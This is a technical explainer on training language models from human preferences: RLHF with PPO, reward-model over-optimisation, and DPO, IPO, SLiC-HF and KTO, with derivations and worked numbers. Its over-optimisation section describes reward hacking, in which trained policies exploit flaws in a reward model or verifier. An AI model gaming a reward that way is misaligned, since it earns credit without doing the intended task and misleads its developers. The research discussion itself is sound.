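# Aligning language models without a learned reward model: preference losses and verifiers

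## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does, and which part the alternatives remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, so after pretraining alone it may follow a question with more questions or loosely related facts. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. RLHF collects many such choices, trains a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

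Since 2023, researchers have developed two families of methods that do without the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives train the language model directly on the human choices. Training against a verifier replaces the reward model with a check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution.

### The pipeline in three steps

The standard version comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their work in three steps. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT the same way, with small changes to the data collection.

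The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to reproduce those answers token by token. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, written π(y|x), which gives the probability of a response y to a prompt x. The policy starts as the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, is kept to measure how far the policy has moved.

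For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter model, replaced its last layer so that it output a single number, and trained it on these pairs. The data were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on a pair about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group about 70% of the time.

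In the third step, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The contractors then preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

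Developers now do much more than this after pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one of several components, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and describes recipes with many rounds of each.

### From choices to scores

To get from "people chose this one" to a number, the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

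P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose the first. A gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100, and equal rewards give an even split.

Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the preference pairs. When the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if people chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they chose the other, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order influence the fit most. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, and adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the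 same hidden score, so the fit treats a real disagreement between two groups of people as noise.

### The objective and the penalty for drift

The policy does not simply chase the score. RLHF maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over them. It is zero when the two models are identical. A response to which the policy gives probability 0.02 and the reference model 0.01 contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Text that the policy writes often and the reference model would almost never write contributes a great deal. The penalty is there, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, put it, to keep the policy from sinking into gibberish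 that happens to exploit flaws in the reward function.

The coefficient β sets the price of drift, and its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy under this objective is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards are one point apart, then at β = 0.5 the best policy makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. At 0.02, the value that Ouyang and colleagues used, the factor would be e⁵⁰, and a policy trained to convergence would put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring responses. Training stops long before that, so the stopping point matters as well as β.

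### What PPO does, and what it keeps in memory

InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In each round of PPO, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the responses, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. A fourth network, the value network or critic, estimates the expected reward. The update raises the probability of responses that do better than this estimate and lowers the probability of those that do worse. PPO also clips the update, so once a probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value (20% in InstructGPT), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective in that round. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds. Hundreds of rounds are typical,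 according to *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up the loop.

| Network | Job | State during PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | writes the responses | in training; starts as the SFT model |
| Reference model | supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | frozen copy of the SFT model |
| Reward model | scores finished responses | frozen |
| Value network (critic) | estimates the expected reward | in training; usually starts as a copy of the reward model |

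The two frozen models need less memory than the others. *HybridFlow* (2024), a paper on RLHF software, points out that they only run forward, so the hardware has to hold only their parameters. Even so, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put PPO's memory use at over three times that of supervised fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated 220 gigabytes with a single example per batch, on hardware with 80 gigabytes per processor. Training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights reduced this to 68 gigabytes, so engineering can solve at least part of the memory problem.

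Stability was harder to achieve. Santacroce and colleagues call PPO's performance highly inconsistent. On a dataset of questions from the StackExchange sites, their standard PPO models learned to repeat their own answers, and repeated training attempts did not fix the problem. They attribute the drop in quality on this dataset to PPO exploiting flaws in the reward model.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model approximates people's judgement from a limited set of their choices. If a language model is optimised against it for long enough, the true quality of the responses stops rising and begins to fall. Training past that point is called over-optimisation. A closely related term, reward hacking, means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task.

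Measuring this with real people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model to supply the labels instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a policy against a proxy while recording the gold score.

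The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted a simple law:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and R is the gain in gold score. This β is a constant fitted to the curve, not the penalty coefficient in the training objective, which Gao and colleagues set to zero for these runs. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). By this law, whatever the constants, a policy is no better than the model it started from once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

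Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the peak came later and was higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the peak occurred.

Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and one of their examples shows what the failure looks like from close up. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With ten samples the winner was "A sponge", at a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, the proxy's top choice was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. (Single prompts are erratic. At 30,000 samples the winner was a passable answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to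 0.55. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.)

Noise alone cannot explain why the score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, responses two points above average on the proxy would, on average, be one point above average in true reward. More proxy reward would still mean more true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) adds that reinforcement learning is especially exposed to this problem because it keeps using the reward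 model to score the policy's newest responses.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this drift, but it helped little in Gao and colleagues' runs. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have, and at any given KL the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger limitation is that the gold model only stands in for human judgment, so the experiment leaves out all the ways people's labels can differ from what they want.

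*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarified how much drift a given dataset can support by repeating the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, further drift adds no true reward and may reduce it. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%. The measured peaks fit this form closely, but for the smallest proxy plain log M fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

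### Taking the reward model out

Preference losses remove the reward model by algebra. The exact solution above relates the best policy to the reward, so it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. The policy can then be fitted directly to the preference pairs, as DPO does with the Bradley-Terry loss. This approach still uses human comparisons, but it needs no reward model or value network, and the basic version doesn't sample new responses during training.

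Unlike preference losses, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning and removes the need to compare answers. The policy still writes responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm still updates it, but the reward now comes from a verifier. This limits RLVR to tasks where someone can state what counts as correct. Using a judge model that applies a rubric or a written rule as the verifier widens the range of tasks, but it means a neural network is scoring the responses again.

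Without a separate reward model, training still optimizes a measure that may differ from what people want. In DPO, that measure is an implicit reward, fitted to the same limited comparisons that a reward model would have used. Aouad and colleagues' upper limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, so in their model, removing the reward model does not raise the limit. Rafailov and colleagues found the familiar pattern, in which output quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, in three different preference losses.

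One advantage of a program is that it applies the same rule to strange responses as to ordinary ones. But it can still accept a wrong answer, and reinforcement learning will reinforce whatever the program accepts. Only experiments can show how often training leads a model to produce wrong answers that the program accepts.

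## How Direct Preference Optimization trains on preference pairs

DPO replaces the last two steps of RLHF with a single loss on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective and the Bradley-Terry formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

### The derivation in four steps

**1. Solve the objective for its best policy.** The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so it fits inside the same average as the reward:

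E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and r/β is the same as log exp(r/β). The task is now to minimise

E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), fixes that, at the cost of an extra term that the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

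π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reweighted reference model described earlier, with its normalising constant Z(x) included. Z(x) has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, responses of 100 tokens alone contribute about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms.

**2. Turn the solution round.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

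r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute because a language model gives the probability of any response. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt.

**3. Put this reward into Bradley-Terry.** The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels:

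P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

**4. Fit the policy to the recorded choices.** The unknown π* gives way to the policy in training, π, and training makes the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

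The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. This quantity is called the implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

Writing rewards as β log(π/π_ref), where π is a policy, does not limit which choices they can predict or which policies can be best. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of such equivalent reward functions contains exactly one of this form, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

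### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β × w × [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

where w = σ(implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c)

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight w scales this push. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. It rises towards 1 for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly by a wide margin and falls towards 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

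Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weight, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. They blame the unconstrained lowering, since a log-probability has no lower bound and the method can keep reducing it indefinitely. In DPO, the push weakens as the margin widens.

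Here is one pair with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −42 |
| Difference | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44, down from 0.69 before training. The weight is σ(−0.6), or about 0.35. If the policy had moved equally far the wrong way, to a margin of −0.6, the loss would be 1.04 and the weight 0.65.

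The reference model gave the rejected response about 7 times the probability of the chosen one, and the policy now gives the chosen response about 55 times the probability of the rejected one. Even after this change, the implicit rewards predict that only 65 in 100 people would pick the chosen response. Predicting 95 in 100 takes an implicit reward margin of 3. At β = 0.1, the log-probability difference between the two responses would have to shift by 30 from its value under the reference model, rather than the current 6. At β = 0.5, a shift of 6 is enough. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller shift produces the same predicted preference.

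The policy affects the loss only through the gap between its log-probabilities for the two responses. Values of −45 and −49 would therefore give exactly the same loss, although both responses would then be less likely than before training.

### A training run and its cost

For each preference pair, the software runs the policy over both responses and sums the token log-probabilities of each, then does the same with the reference model. The loss depends on the model outputs only through these four sums, and gradients flow only through the policy's two. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of one millionth and β = 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, lists the same learning rate and β = 0.1 as defaults. DPO caught on in late 2023, and Lambert attributes the delay partly to the time people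 took to find such a low learning rate.

The reference model, normally the SFT model, should resemble the model that wrote the responses. If the responses come from an unknown model, as in many public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference.

DPO training logs usually show the implicit rewards, the margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. In the 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between that share and the quality of a DPO model's outputs, so someone still has to sample responses and judge them. The logs also don't show how far the policy has drifted on its own text, because the basic method never samples any. RLHF runs measure that drift during training, and some implementations adjust the penalty in response.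 With DPO, the developer chooses β before training and sees its effect afterwards.

Because the pairs and the reference model never change, the software can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and remove the reference model from memory. Lambert estimates that this saves half of peak memory, but Srivastava and Aggarwal count 18 bytes per parameter for a policy in training and only 2 for a frozen model, which would make the saving about a tenth.

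By the same accounting, DPO needs about 140 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO needs about 280, mostly because PPO also trains a value network. DPO also avoids generating text during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies generation as the main bottleneck of PPO, since tokens must be generated one at a time. DPO works on finished responses, whose tokens the hardware can process in parallel, so its computing requirements are close to those of supervised fine-tuning. But the policy never tries responses that aren't in the dataset.

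The computing time saved can still be modest. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, PPO reached its best performance in under two hours on eight processors (under 16 processor-hours), while one pass of DPO over the data took under three hours on four (under 12). DPO probably saved more engineering work than computing time. In *Lecture 6*, a talk that accompanies the book, Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and most openly available "aligned" models had only been through SFT.

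### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and an existing sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six preference pairs per opening. Since the classifier supplied the labels, its score was the true reward, and the experimenters could plot reward against KL divergence exactly. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. No method can beat the exact solution of the objective at the same KL, so that version of PPO must not have reached the optimum. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO optimised well, but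 weaker evidence about what a better PPO implementation could have done.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts. Training started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and used human comparisons from an earlier project. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO held up better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

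Human raters also compared the two methods directly and preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary and 47% when it did not. This difference is consistent with GPT-4's observed tendency to favor longer, more repetitive summaries. With the conciseness prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (65%).

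The third task was to answer a single query from Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 compared each answer with the one that people had chosen in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen answers, and it did about as well as picking the best of 128 sampled answers (best-of-128). The paper has no proper PPO result for this task because the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried never did better than the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. The only direct comparison with PPO on human preferences therefore comes from the Reddit summaries and the news test that reused the same models.

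Both the preference data and the GPT-4 judge could be unreliable. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen answer was 11, which GPT-4 preferred as direct and accurate.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimal policy if they use the same reference model and β. It relies on three assumptions and does not show which policy a particular training run will produce.

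People's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single hidden score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits those preferences, and the reward that both methods are meant to recover does not exist.

The network also has to be able to represent the best policy. DPO uses the same network to score responses and to write them, so any limit on the policies it can represent also limits the rewards it can fit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, expect the resulting error to be small for large networks.

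Finally, there must be enough comparisons, and they must cover the responses that matter. Yang and colleagues assume that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Coverage is the harder requirement. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. In RLHF, the KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference model is 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the first. The reward model would also give C a score, though possibly an inaccurate one.

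Even when all three assumptions hold, the best policy, which is the optimum the two objectives share, can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Its gap in log-probability between the two responses is the reference model's gap plus 1/β times the reward difference. In the worked example the reference gap was −2, so at β = 0.1 the true rewards have to differ by more than 0.2 before the best policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues count this requirement as a further condition for the equivalence, although the algebra above does not use it.

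### The reward that remains

DPO fits a reward, which Lambert notes readers often miss. People often call it "reward-free" because it has no separate reward model. After training, anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute the reward for a new response by subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's and multiplying the difference by β.

An implicit reward and an explicit reward model can judge new responses differently even when they are trained on the same data, with the same loss, from the same starting model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward was consistently less accurate than an explicit reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to how each score is computed. An explicit reward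 model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to capture meaning. The implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens, so it depends much more on the exact wording.

Razin and colleagues showed this with a deliberately simple test. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The four chosen replies expressed agreement, and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models toward ranking the paraphrases in the wrong order.

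The result was milder on real data. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat, explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated ones. The implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both. So the main weakness of the implicit reward is in judging reworded text.

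A policy can also rank answers accurately without being able to generate them. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet the policy never produced a valid route. A pair is ranked correctly if the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is higher for the valid route than for the invalid one. At β = 0.1, making the valid route about 400 times as likely as before can produce a margin of 0.6, but a route that started at one in a billion would still appear less than once in a million attempts.

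## How other preference losses differ

DPO compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, and applies a logistic curve to the difference. Other preference losses change the curve, accept different labels or drop the reference model.

### One form for several losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote several of these losses in a single form. It starts from the gap between two log-ratios:

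h = log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))

L = g(βh), averaged over the preference pairs

Here βh is the implicit reward margin from the DPO loss. The function g is convex and slopes downwards at zero, so every loss of this kind begins by widening the gap. The differences appear as the margin grows:

| Loss | g(m), where m = βh | Effect as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
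| SLiC-HF | max(0, 1 − m) | widens the gap at full strength until m = 1, then stops |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | widens the gap until m = 1, and narrows it again if it overshoots |

At a margin of 1.5, for example, DPO still pushes to increase the margin at about a third of its initial strength, the hinge loss in SLiC-HF has zero gradient, and IPO pushes to reduce the margin.

The curves come from the statistics of yes-or-no prediction, since a preference label records whether people chose the first response. As with DPO, each loss has the same best policy as RLHF with a reward model trained with the same curve.

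Near the reference model, where margins are small, the smooth losses behave similarly. Each is roughly a quadratic, with a linear term that widens the margin and a second term that penalises its square. Relative to the linear term, the penalty is half as strong in the logistic loss as in the squared loss, so DPO needs about twice the β to penalise the margin as strongly. Both penalties cover only the responses in the dataset, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF.

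Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with these curves and several others, over a wide range of β, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All the curves reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. On this task, then, changing the curve achieved little that retuning β could not. (A later method, χPO, keeps the logistic curve and changes the log-ratio inside it.)

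### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses a problem that arises when every label for a pair favours the same response. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this preference a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The best policy's log-ratio gap is the reward difference divided by β, so the gap is also infinite and B gets probability zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this happens whatever the value of β.

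Small samples of people often agree unanimously, even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer A, three of them will all give the same answer about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. DPO's loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, so in practice the gap grows until training ends or other pairs conflict with it. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward model underfits the labels and never outputs infinite rewards, an accidental protection that DPO lacks.

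Their remedy starts from a more general objective. The policy maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′|x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ that supplies competing responses, p is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function goes to infinity as q approaches 1, which is how the reward can overwhelm the KL penalty. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which never exceeds 1.

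The reward for a response is then its average win rate against μ. IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, so it can handle circular preferences, which no set of scores fits. If μ produces the three responses in such a circle equally often, each has a win rate of one half and the best policy is the reference model. But a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so the best policy changes with μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence in detail.

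For recorded pairs, the loss is

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

The 2 appears because each pair enters the calculation twice. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β. With the order reversed, the target is 0. The value that fits both best lies halfway between them. (The β here is half the β in the shared form, where the target is 1/β.)

At β = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5. At that gap, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is e⁵, or about 148, times what it is under the reference model, and IPO stops widening the gap. The pair in the earlier worked example had reached a gap of 6, so IPO would shrink it back toward 5.

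If many people label the same pair and a share q of them prefer the first response, the gap that minimizes the loss is log(q/(1 − q))/β under DPO and (2q − 1)/(2β) under IPO. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority gives a gap of 13.9 under DPO and 3 under IPO. A 99% majority gives 46 under DPO and 4.9 under IPO, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite gap under DPO and a gap of 5 under IPO.

IPO's target is the same for every one-way pair, whether the chosen response was far or only slightly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target also has to outweigh the reference model's own ranking. In the worked example, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response was 2 lower than for the rejected one. A target of 5 leaves the chosen response about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. At β = 0.5 the target is only 1, so the loss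 reaches zero while the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that, as with DPO, each response's own probability can still move far from its starting value.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with two to four possible actions and left language models to future work. In one problem with three actions, they recorded one comparison for each pair, and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO put all its probability on that action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

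### SLiC-HF: a hinge and an imitation term

SLiC-HF appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO. The name stands for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. The original loss, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, has no reference model in it:

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_c|x) + log π(y_r|x)) − λ log π(y_t|x)

The version in the shared form divides by the reference probabilities and leaves out the second term. In the original, the hinge term is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so this happens when the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on a target text y_t, which can be a human-written answer or the best of several samples from the SFT model. This term keeps the policy near the SFT model without a second copy of the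 weights in memory.

SLiC-HF used the same Reddit summaries as the DPO experiments. Applied directly to the human comparisons, its loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. The suspected cause was training on summaries written by other models. The best checkpoint still had an 83% win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model.

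A second version trained stably and reached 86%. It drew eight summaries per post from the SFT model and used the ranking model to choose the pairs, so the method again relied on a learned judge. Human raters preferred a 770-million-parameter model trained this way to an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%. The smaller model's summaries were longer (37 words against 33), and the two models did about equally well once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

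### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

Preference pairs are scarce in everyday use, where a person usually sees one answer and at most gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, trains on such single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

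λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad response

The reference point z₀ stands for the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio r over the policy's own responses. A good response lowers the loss only if its log-ratio rises relative to that average. If training raises probabilities indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the loss does not change.

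Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it. It matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO treats this estimate as a constant when computing gradients. The estimate is biased, and it requires an extra forward pass and at least two examples in each batch.

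Suppose z₀ is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The chosen response from the worked example (r = 2) has a loss of 0.48, and the rejected one (r = −4) has a loss of 0.38. KTO's gradient is largest for responses whose log-ratio is close to z₀ and shrinks as the log-ratio moves away in either direction, whereas DPO gives most weight to the pairs the model ranks most wrongly. KTO is therefore less likely to fit mislabelled examples, but it may also fail to fit correct examples that are hard to learn.

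The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio (λ_D × number of good examples) / (λ_U × number of bad examples) between 1 and 1.5. With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, this puts λ_D between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest a ratio below 1.

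The KTO paper tested whether the method depended on paired data by discarding 90% of the good responses before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The model still did at least as well as a DPO model trained on all the pairs. A second test kept only one response per prompt from a set of human-rated conversations, which removed 72% of the data. A Mistral model trained with KTO on the remainder beat the dataset's own answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data. Each figure had a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result is best read as KTO matching DPO with much less data.

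KTO's largest gain over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it raised one model's accuracy from 40% to 53.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two were within half a point. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO when the labels are already judgements of single responses, especially if good and bad examples are unbalanced, and also when preference pairs are noisy or contradictory. It predicts that DPO will work better on clean, consistent pairs. KTO still needs the reference model, and usually a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's.

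### ORPO: preferences during supervised fine-tuning

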